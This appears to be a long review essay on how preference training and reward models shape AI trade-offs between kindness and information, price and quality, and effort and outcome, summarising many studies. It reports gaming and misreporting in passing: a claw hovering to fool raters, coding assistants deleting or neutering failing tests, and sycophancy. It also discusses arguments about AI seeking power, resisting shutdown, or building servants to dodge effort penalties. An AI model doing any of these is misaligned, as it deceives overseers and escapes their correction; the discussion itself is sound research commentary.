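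The instructions may explain part of the exaggeration. Murthy and colleagues told the models to give informative feedback "rather than make someone feel good", or the reverse. This wording encourages a model to drop the other goal. A policy that does so follows the instruction well, but may still be a poor imitation of a person trying to be kind.

A small reasoning budget also raised φ by about 0.2 when the models had no stated goal. We can't compare this with human results, because every participant had a goal. In models told to be kind, reasoning strengthened a pattern that Murthy and colleagues associate with sycophancy, in which the model puts a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on informing the listener and on actually pleasing her.

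#### Eight training runs

To find out where such balances come from, Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and a public one from Anthropic, using two methods, DPO and PPO. They did eight runs, one for each combination of model, dataset and method. In each run, they first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers in the dataset, then trained it on preferences. They fitted the politeness model to copies saved during training.

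Most of the change came in the first quarter of preference training. Qwen ended with a higher weight on information than Llama under both datasets and both methods. The dataset had a smaller effect than the base model, in the expected direction. UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on information, while Anthropic's data, which emphasises harmlessness, led to more weight on kindness. Murthy and colleagues conclude that feedback shifts a path that the base model has already set. This agrees with Christian and colleagues' evidence that reward models inherit value biases.

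"Base model" is a loose term here, though, because both starting models had already received instruction tuning from their makers. The lasting difference between Qwen and Llama could come from that tuning as well as from pretraining.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a different reward model would have produced a different policy, because all four PPO runs used the same one, ArmoRM. Changing the dataset in those runs changed the fine-tuning examples, and presumably the prompts, but not the function that scored the answers. The DPO runs used different preferences but had no separate reward model.

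The reward model may have mattered. All four PPO runs ended with a φ of about 0.7, whereas under DPO, Qwen reached almost 1 with both datasets and Llama stayed more balanced. The PPO runs shared a reward model, ArmoRM, which could explain why their results were similar. But the algorithm and its settings also differed between the two groups, and ArmoRM's training data included parts of both datasets, so other explanations are possible. Four more PPO runs with a second reward model would have made the result much easier to interpret.

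### Matching choices without matching sensitivities

A policy can make the same choices as people in the tested situations and still weigh the goals differently. In an invented example, an angler is choosing between a basic fishing reel and a better one that has 20 more points of quality and costs $40 more. On an ordinary shopping trip, each point of quality adds 0.05 to the better reel's score and each extra dollar subtracts 0.04. When she is treating herself, each point adds 0.07 and each dollar subtracts 0.02. A policy uses the ordinary weights in both cases but adds 1.2 to the better reel's score when the purchase is a treat. The table shows how likely the angler and the policy are to choose the better reel.

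| Extra cost | Angler, ordinary | Angler, treat | Policy, ordinary | Policy, treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 35% | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| $80 | 10% | 45% | 10% | 27% |

At the first price, nobody could distinguish the policy from the angler. At the second, the policy is too reluctant to buy the treat, because it will still give up only $1.25 for a point of quality, while the angler will now give up $3.50. A researcher has to vary price and quality separately in each context to detect this difference.

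*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) uses about 140,000 questions about 100 products, each offered in a standard and a premium version. Some questions began with a cue that encourages people to think about enjoyment, such as a remark that the purchase "feels like a reasonable treat". Others began with a cue that encourages people to think about practical use, such as replacing something worn out. There were five such pairs of cues. Sun and colleagues also raised the premium price in steps until it doubled, and separately made small changes to the quality of the premium version.

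All 12 models chose the premium version more often after a cue about enjoyment than after a practical cue, as people do. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose it after the enjoyment cue. The effect was largest when the shopper described the purchase as a treat and smallest when she paid with a gift card. Across the two kinds of cue, doubling the premium version's relative price made models 15 percentage points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely.

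The sensitivities were less human-like. The theory that Sun and colleagues tested predicts that a cue about enjoyment makes people care less about price and more about quality. They could measure this in ten of the models, because answer probabilities were not available for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the 50 combinations of model and cue, 26% changed in both predicted ways, 12% changed in the opposite way on both, and 62% matched the prediction for only one of the two. If each direction had depended on a coin toss, the expected shares would be 25%, 25% and 50%. The models therefore matched both predictions about as often as expected by chance, though they contradicted both less often. No model matched both predictions on all five cues.

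However, this test is stricter than a test of the trade-off rate. The 62% are cases in which a model became less sensitive to both price and quality, or more sensitive to both. Suppose the weight on quality falls from 0.05 to 0.04 while the weight on price falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The model fails the test because its weight on quality fell, yet it now gives up $2 per point of quality instead of $1.25, which is a change in the direction the theory predicts. Comparing the ratio of the two weights would show how many of the 62% are like this, while the 12% would fail either test.

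The policy in the example only adds a fixed bonus, but the models did more. Cues had the largest effect when a model was undecided without them, and also when a product was neither clearly a luxury nor clearly a necessity. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models sort purchases into categories, as the theory says people do. On a later question with no cue, the share of premium choices was 49% after eight questions with practical cues and 74% after eight with enjoyment cues. The models may therefore share the sorting step of the human process but not the next step, in which the category changes how much price and quality matter.

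More capable models did not consistently behave more like people. Step-by-step reasoning changed both sensitivities as predicted in all four Qwen 3 models only when the cue was close to an explicit instruction about what to focus on. With the other cues, its effect was inconsistent.

The human side of the comparison is also weaker than the title suggests. Sun and colleagues based their predictions on a theory of choice and earlier studies of shoppers, and did not ask people the same questions. A pattern that holds for a population may not hold for many of its members. Without matched human data, nobody knows how often a single person would pass the test that models passed 26% of the time.

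The models were also giving advice, since each question asked which option the shopper should choose. A good salesperson might recommend the premium version to someone who wants a treat without changing her own view of what quality is worth. A rater who approves of the thorough repair differs in the same way from a developer who has to write it. All 12 models had finished training, so the study offers no evidence on whether a reward model caused the differences.

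### Changing only the reward model

None of these three studies included the test proposed earlier, which trains policies from the same starting model against reward models fitted to raters with different trade-offs. In the example given for that test, one group of developers accepts 10 minutes of review per prevented crash, another accepts 60, and the starting model's rate is 30.

Suppose each minute subtracts 0.02 points for both groups and for the starting model. A prevented crash then adds 0.2 points for the first group, 1.2 for the second and 0.6 for the starting model. Under the formula for the ideal trained policy, the scores divided by the KL penalty's weight β add to the starting model's own log-probabilities, so the weights add too. If *w* is the weight on a prevented crash and *c* the weight on a minute, the trained policy's rate is

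$$\frac{w_{\text{start}} + w_{\text{raters}}/\beta}{c_{\text{start}} + c_{\text{raters}}/\beta}$$

This gives a prediction for each group before training begins.

| β | Policy trained for the 10-minute group | Policy trained for the 60-minute group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 0.1 | 12 minutes | 57 minutes |

If reward models pass on human trade-offs, the two policies should separate roughly as the table shows. If earlier training has fixed the balance, both should stay near 30 minutes even at a small β. If optimisation upsets the balance, they may separate at first and then drift from the predicted rates as training continues, for example because both reward models overrate tests. These outcomes can occur together, so the experimenter should measure the policies throughout training and at several values of β.

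The measurements must also show where a difference between groups of raters disappears. Each group would judge the same pairs of fixes, with review time and prevented crashes varying separately. The experimenter would use some of the pairs to estimate the rate at which each group trades review time against prevented crashes, train a reward model on the group's judgments of other pairs, and measure the reward model's rate on a third set. If the groups differ but their reward models do not, the difference was lost in fitting the reward models, and if the reward models differ but the policies do not, it was lost in training the policies.

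The groups should otherwise be as similar as possible. Developers who accept long reviews may also like longer explanations, and a policy could learn that preference instead. Experimenters could avoid this by randomly assigning raters to one of two sets of instructions, one describing a shop that can't risk another crash and the other a team with almost no time for reviews. This would give a cleaner causal test, but only of trade-offs that the experimenter had induced. A second version with groups that already disagree would show whether the result holds for people's own values.

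Both policies should start from the same copy of the model and train on the same prompts, with the same settings and several random seeds. Neither should first train on its group's preferred answers, as the models in Murthy and colleagues' runs did, because it could then learn the trade-off from those answers before the reward model had any effect. A control policy would train against a reward model fitted to the same pairs with the votes shuffled. Any change it shared with the other policies would come from the training process rather than the raters' preferences.

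At the end, people from each group and all the policies would face the same new decisions. If the raters had judged only fixes for ordinary days, these decisions would include outages. The experimenter would compare how often the people and policies chose the repair, and how much each extra minute and each prevented crash affected their choices. The experimenter would need to fit κ separately from the trade-off rate, because a small β makes a policy more consistent even if its rate does not change.

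Repeating the experiment with a second starting model would allow the influence of the raters to be compared directly with that of earlier training. If two policies with the same starting model but different reward models ended 40 minutes apart, while two with different starting models but the same reward model ended 5 minutes apart, the raters would have had more influence. The opposite result would suggest that earlier training had already set the balance.

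## Effort against outcome

The web shop example counts only the time a developer spends reviewing a fix as effort. It leaves out the computing time the assistant uses, which somebody pays for, and the hours the developer saves by not writing the fix herself. People deciding how thorough to be mostly weigh their own hours, so whether a policy balances effort against outcome as they do depends on whose effort is counted.

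### Effort that raters never see

Suppose the assistant can produce the thorough repair after either two minutes or two hours of computing, with identical code at the end. Neither a rater nor a reward model that scores only the finished output can distinguish the two cases. The rater spends time reading the code, so her choices can reflect how much weight she gives to review time. But she can at most imagine the hours a developer would have needed, because she only judges the work.

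Comparisons of this kind don't reflect how much work the model did, except in a live product, where raters have waited for each answer. A policy may also learn to limit its effort from sources other than raters' comparisons. Developers can add a penalty for effort, and the base model may have learned from people's writing roughly when people give up.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can account for most of the cost of a run. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that they made up 94.7% of the cost in the median run. For GPT-5.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions, the share rose from 76.7% to 85.5% when the effort setting went up one level. Higher settings often brought only small gains in accuracy.

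Providers leave much of the trade-off between effort and outcome to the customer, who chooses an effort level before the assistant starts work. Wei et al. (2026) note in *Exstill* that every provider sells thinking as a setting. OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from none to max, and OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output tokens. Google's Gemini has a similar setting, whose lowest level minimises delay and cost.

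### A price for each minute

Suppose the quality of a fix is 4 times the square root of the minutes *t* spent on it, and each minute costs *c* points. The best amount of work maximises

$$4\sqrt{t} - c\,t$$

One more minute adds about 2/√*t* points of quality, which shrinks as the work goes on. Work should stop when this gain has fallen to *c*, which happens at

$$t^{*} = \frac{4}{c^{2}}$$

The best time is 100 minutes when the effort penalty is 0.2, and 400 minutes when it is 0.1. The table shows the results when the true penalty is 0.2 but a policy has learned a different one.

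| Learned price per minute | Minutes worked | Quality | Cost at the true price | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.18 | 123 | 44.4 | 24.7 | 19.8 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1,600 | 160 | 320 | −160 |

If the penalty on effort is 10% too low, the policy works 23% longer but loses only about 1% of the benefit. If the penalty is half as high as it should be, the policy works four times as long and loses all of the benefit. A penalty twice as high as it should be loses only a quarter, so in this example it is much safer to set the penalty too high than too low. With no penalty, quality keeps rising with effort, and the policy works until something else stops it, such as a token limit.

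The exact numbers depend on the square root. If quality stopped rising once the order page passed its tests, a policy with no penalty for effort would neither gain nor lose by continuing, so when it stopped would depend on its habits from earlier training.

### What reward models learn about length

Raters do feel the time it takes to read an answer, and length is the simplest measure of that time. If they counted it against an answer, we would expect reward models to favour the shorter of two equally good answers. Older reward models favoured the longer one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B predicted their choice 81% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but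 only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Its scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly.

To remove the bias, Zhao and colleagues trained a small second network to predict the reward model's score from length alone. They then trained the reward model further so that its scores still fitted the raters' choices but correlated as little as possible with that prediction. The two accuracies moved closer together, to 74% and 66%, while overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%.

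The researchers also used each reward model to relabel the same 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained policies on those labels with DPO. All policies with the same base model started from the same copy of it.

| Base model | Answer length, original reward model | Answer length, corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 254 tokens | 174 tokens |
| Gemma2-9B | 267 tokens | 189 tokens |

This experiment comes fairly close to the one proposed at the end of the previous section, because only the reward model changed and the policies' behaviour changed with it. It is good evidence that a policy can learn a preference about length from a learned reward model. However, the two reward models differed because of the researchers' correction, not because their raters valued reading time differently, so the result does not show that the policies learned how people weigh reading time against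 other goals.

Zhao and colleagues also question their own target of removing every link between length and score. Raters often prefer a thorough explanation with evidence to a short, vague one, and some users ask for detail. If part of the 58% reflects a real preference for detail, removing the whole link also removes part of a human trade-off. The researchers leave open how much of the link reflects that preference.

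Changing an answer's length while keeping its correctness fixed separates the two explanations better. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another*, using grade-school mathematics questions from the GSM8K test set. For each question, a language model wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words. A reward model that tracked only correctness would score the padded and unpadded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

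None of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested did so. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually scored it above the wrong answer when it was padded. Several of the newer models showed the opposite bias and were more likely to score the short, wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect.

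A busy reader would also mark down 300 words of padding, but these models penalize it too heavily, since someone who needs the right answer would presumably read for another minute to get it. The models also don't apply the same penalty per word everywhere. Across a broad set of prompts, Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models with this problem, tended to give higher scores to longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.27.

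Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding the direction in each reward model's internal activations that separates padded from unpadded correct answers, then removing it. This avoids subtracting a fixed amount per token, which had side effects in Lamparth and colleagues' earlier experiment. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a mathematics question, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, perhaps because few of the 64 answers were as heavily padded as those in the test.

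### Length rewards set by designers

For mathematics and code, developers can skip the raters and write the price of length into the reward themselves. Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a weighted sum of three rewards. An automatic check rewarded correct answers, one formula rewarded length and another rewarded the right format. No learned reward model was involved. For a solution of ℓ tokens and a target of *L* tokens, the length reward was proportional to

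$$R(\ell) = \begin{cases} \ell/L & \text{if } \ell \le L \\ 2 - \ell/L & \text{if } L < \ell \le 2L \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > 2L \end{cases}$$

The target fell from 256 tokens to 87 during training, so that the policy could first find solutions and then learn to shorten them. Holding the target at 87 throughout produced solutions of almost the same length but only 82.7% accuracy. The table compares the model before training with two versions trained on the falling target.

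| Version | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Accuracy on GSM8K | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 83.55% | 258.4 |
| Length-heavy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 85.37% | 92.3 |
| Correctness-heavy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 87.34% | 93.5 |

Training cut the length of solutions by nearly two thirds without reducing accuracy, so most of the original tokens were unnecessary for these problems. Changing the weights had less effect. One version weighted length four times as heavily relative to correctness as the other, but their solutions differed in length by only about one token and in accuracy by two percentage points. In the square-root example, by contrast, a fourfold change in the weight on time would change the working time sixteenfold.

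This is probably because the formula sets a target length instead of penalizing every token. Up to 87 tokens, longer solutions earn more reward. Hammoud and colleagues also tried a formula that gave the full length reward to any solution within the target. On GSM8K, average length fell from 89 to 70 tokens and accuracy from 86.2% to 84.6%. On harder competition problems, length fell from 201 to 112 tokens and accuracy from 37.4% to 30.8%. The shape of the length reward therefore affected the balance between brevity and accuracy more than its weight did, at least for this one model and these short limits.

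Like some reward models, the length-heavy weights could also favour a wrong answer over a correct one. If correctness and length have the same maximum reward before weighting, a wrong solution of exactly 87 tokens earns 0.6, while a correct one of 174 tokens earns 0.3. Any correct solution longer than about 130 tokens scores below the wrong one. This did little visible damage on GSM8K, presumably because the policy could solve most of the problems within the target length.

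Hammoud and colleagues chose the weights and targets themselves, without asking people how many tokens a percentage point of accuracy is worth. Some other methods they describe let the user state a length in the prompt, which leaves the trade-off to the person waiting for the answer.

### Whether a lazy AI would stay lazy

A few writers have proposed penalizing effort heavily as a safety measure. *Laziness in AI*, a forum post, starts from the worry that an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek money, computing power and protection against being shut down. Most people don't behave like this, which the post attributes partly to their dislike of hard work. It suggests, for example, making half of the AI's utility depend on doing little work in the next hour.

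Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against this idea in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first argue that lazy people are not easily satisfied. Someone who claims to have no great ambitions might still ask a reliable genie to wipe out malaria, because asking takes no effort. As an agent becomes more capable, the same effort achieves more, so a dislike of effort restrains it less.

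The square-root example makes this point even more strongly. An assistant that is twice as productive, with a quality of 8√*t* instead of 4√*t*, has a best working time of 400 minutes at a price of 0.2, up from 100. It works four times as long and produces four times the quality, with no change in how much it dislikes effort. (A task on which extra quality soon became worthless would give a different result.)

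They also argue that a lazy agent might build a harder-working one, just as a person who hates work would gladly create a servant to do all of it. A penalty on the agent's own working time would not cover the time the servant spends working. Even an agent that doesn't try to minimise work, and simply stops when the job is done, might find building such a servant as easy as doing the job.

One reply to the forum post suggests penalizing the AI for the physical energy needed to reach a goal. In principle, the penalty would also cover a servant's work, though the AI would have to predict it. Another reply compares the proposal to quantilizers and warns that even a tiny chance of a harmful step adds up over enough actions.

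Third, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could train a model to talk and act like a lazy person, or penalise it for working too hard on practice problems. They doubt that companies would pay for this, since tenacious agents are more profitable. They also predict that the result would be a superficial fix, which would fail as developers pushed the system towards something as hard as curing cancer. They argue that planning to push the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than planning to push it a little, not too hard, and without building anything that pushes harder.

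The argument about servants shows a real gap in any penalty that covers only an agent's own work. However, the overall case depends mostly on the claim about simple structures, which is a prediction about superintelligence that no experiment has tested. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their analogies as simplifications of reasoning that is harder to convey. Hammoud and colleagues' results show that training can make a model much more efficient on a narrow task, but they provide little evidence about whether that efficiency would last in a system that plans for itself.

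### Shortcuts and overwork

Sceptics reply that training often produces systems that do too little. In one early experiment with human feedback, a simulated claw was rewarded by a learned model of human judgements. It learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made it look to raters as if it had grasped the ball. In another experiment, designers used a formula to reward a robot for the height of a red block's underside, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one, but the robot turned the block upside down. Users have complained that coding assistants deleted failing tests or changed them so that they could never fail.

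Commercial pressure has a similar effect. If two models look equally good at coding but one costs twice as much to run, a company will probably drop the expensive one. Effort then counts against a model when the company chooses between them, even if it didn't in the raters' comparisons. Sceptics conclude that training favours systems that cut corners over systems with vast ambitions, since those ambitions would waste resources during training.

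These cases show that a policy can learn to do less than people wanted, but they are weaker evidence that it has learned to save effort. A hovering claw earned the same approval as a successful grasp and was easier to discover, so training could find it first even if effort was not penalised. If developers block one shortcut, training may find another, or it may produce a policy that does the full task. A policy could also work very hard to find a shortcut, so taking shortcuts is compatible with the kind of persistence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

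Recent reasoning models can keep working after a person would have stopped. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, cite a finding that such models write lengthy reasoning even for sums like 2 + 2. The small gains at high effort settings in *The Reasoning Tax* suggest the same pattern, with more computation used. Hu and Wang say these models are trained on verifiable rewards, which do not penalize extra tokens unless developers add a length reward.

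An all-or-nothing reward, like the one NVIDIA used for its software specialist, could encourage persistence in agents too. An agent that stops and reports that it can't repair the order page earns zero, the same as one that works for another hour and fails. If that hour offers a 2% chance of success, continuing earns more on average, whereas many developers would stop and ask a colleague. How often trained agents continue in such cases also depends on time limits and their earlier training, so the form of the reward alone is not enough to predict it.

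### Thinking time in people and models

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues compared the effort people and reasoning models spent on seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic and puzzles with coloured grids. MIT News reported that the problems that took people longest were also those on which the models generated the most tokens. Both spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on the grid puzzles.

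Hu and Wang report that, among problems of the same kind, the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's reasoning length and human response time averaged 0.57, which means that reasoning length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times. Across the averages for the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97, but this figure is based on only seven points.

Even a perfect correlation would leave the price of effort unknown. Suppose problems differ in how much they repay thought, so that quality is *a*√*t* and *a* varies from problem to problem. The best thinking time is then *a*²/4*c*², and its logarithm is

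$$\log t^{*} = 2\log a - 2\log(2c)$$

Changing the penalty on thinking, *c*, adds the same amount to the logarithm of thinking time for every problem, so the correlation stays the same. A machine with a tenth of the human penalty would think 100 times as long about everything and still match people perfectly on this measure. De Varda and colleagues' result therefore concerns how effort varies with difficulty and does not show that models stop thinking at the same point as people.

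Researchers also disagree about whether the extra tokens improve accuracy. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, changed the length of the reasoning written by an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and in one condition removed it. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the training data paired harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that models may simply reproduce this pattern.

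Hu and Wang defend the comparison with people, using two sizes of the same open model. At all three effort settings, reasoning length correlated with human response times on every task, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.91. The models wrote more for harder sums than for easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons. This count doesn't measure the size of the difference, so it is consistent with Vankov and colleagues' finding that the difference was small.

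Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort and that the effort setting acts only as an upper limit. But the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and it made almost no difference on arithmetic. Such a weak manipulation could hardly have changed a correlation, and the statistical tests were inconclusive.

They also report that when smaller models learned by imitating the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If the match came only from copying long solutions to hard problems, imitation should have preserved more of it. This suggests that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards contributes to the match, although some recipes, including DeepSeek-R1's, added a learned reward model in a later stage.

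Later comparisons give mixed results. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning* (2025) extends the finding to decisions about content moderation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tests choices between competing explanations. People took longer over longer questions, partly because of reading time, so the study controlled for question length. A clear correlation remained for gpt-oss-120b. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built from invented words. One model, o4-mini, reasoned at greater length on items that took people longer, but the study found no general match between reasoning length and human effort.

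### What models accept for waiting, walking and pain

Having a model trade effort for money shows what price it puts on effort. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or decline offers on her behalf. In one offer, the user would get part of her money back if she waited longer for an appointment. In others, she would walk to a different location, wait longer for food or take an electric shock. The trade-offs involved the user's effort and discomfort, not the model's own computation.

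The researchers varied the payment and fitted a logistic curve to the answers. They defined the price of an inconvenience as the payment a model would accept half the time. The pain column refers to a shock at 50% of the user's tolerance.

| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Waiting 60 minutes for food | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
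| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

All six models are old by now, but the price they put on an hour's wait varied widely, by a factor of 55 between Gemini and Claude. Some models accepted €1 for a ten-hour wait, while some turned down €1,000 for no wait at all. When Cedro and colleagues asked why, the models typically called the free offer suspicious. People are also known to distrust offers that require nothing in return.

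Small changes in wording also changed the prices. When the user described the situation in the first person, GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. Llama's rose from €0.96 to more than €1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese. Cedro and colleagues did not make the same offers to people, so only the extreme cases are clearly unlike human choices. The instability may matter more than the averages, because a single trade-off rate can hardly describe a model whose price depends so heavily on wording.

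A second study from the same group has a human benchmark. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave three models 240 choices between hotel rooms and used fitted weights to calculate what each model would pay for a feature. The human figures come from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel.

| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
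|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$771 | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 |
| Access to the hotel club | HK$437 | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |
| Free cancellation | HK$122 | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 |

All three models valued the view less than the guests did, and they valued club access and free cancellation more. Part of the difference for club access came from the prompt, which described the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails at some length. Without those details, the price Llama put on access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

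Information about the traveller had a much larger effect. When the prompt described a business trip with every expense paid, Gemini's implied willingness to pay for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562. The calculation divides by the weight on price, so it gives enormous values when that weight is close to zero. In the human study, business travellers would pay HK$513 for club access and leisure travellers HK$411, but the comparison is not quite fair because those business travellers may not have been told that their employer would pay for everything. When the prompt instead described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. Reusens and colleagues note that real budget travellers may pay a little more for comfort when the difference in price is small.

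Both studies tested only finished assistants, so neither can tell whether a learned reward model set these prices.
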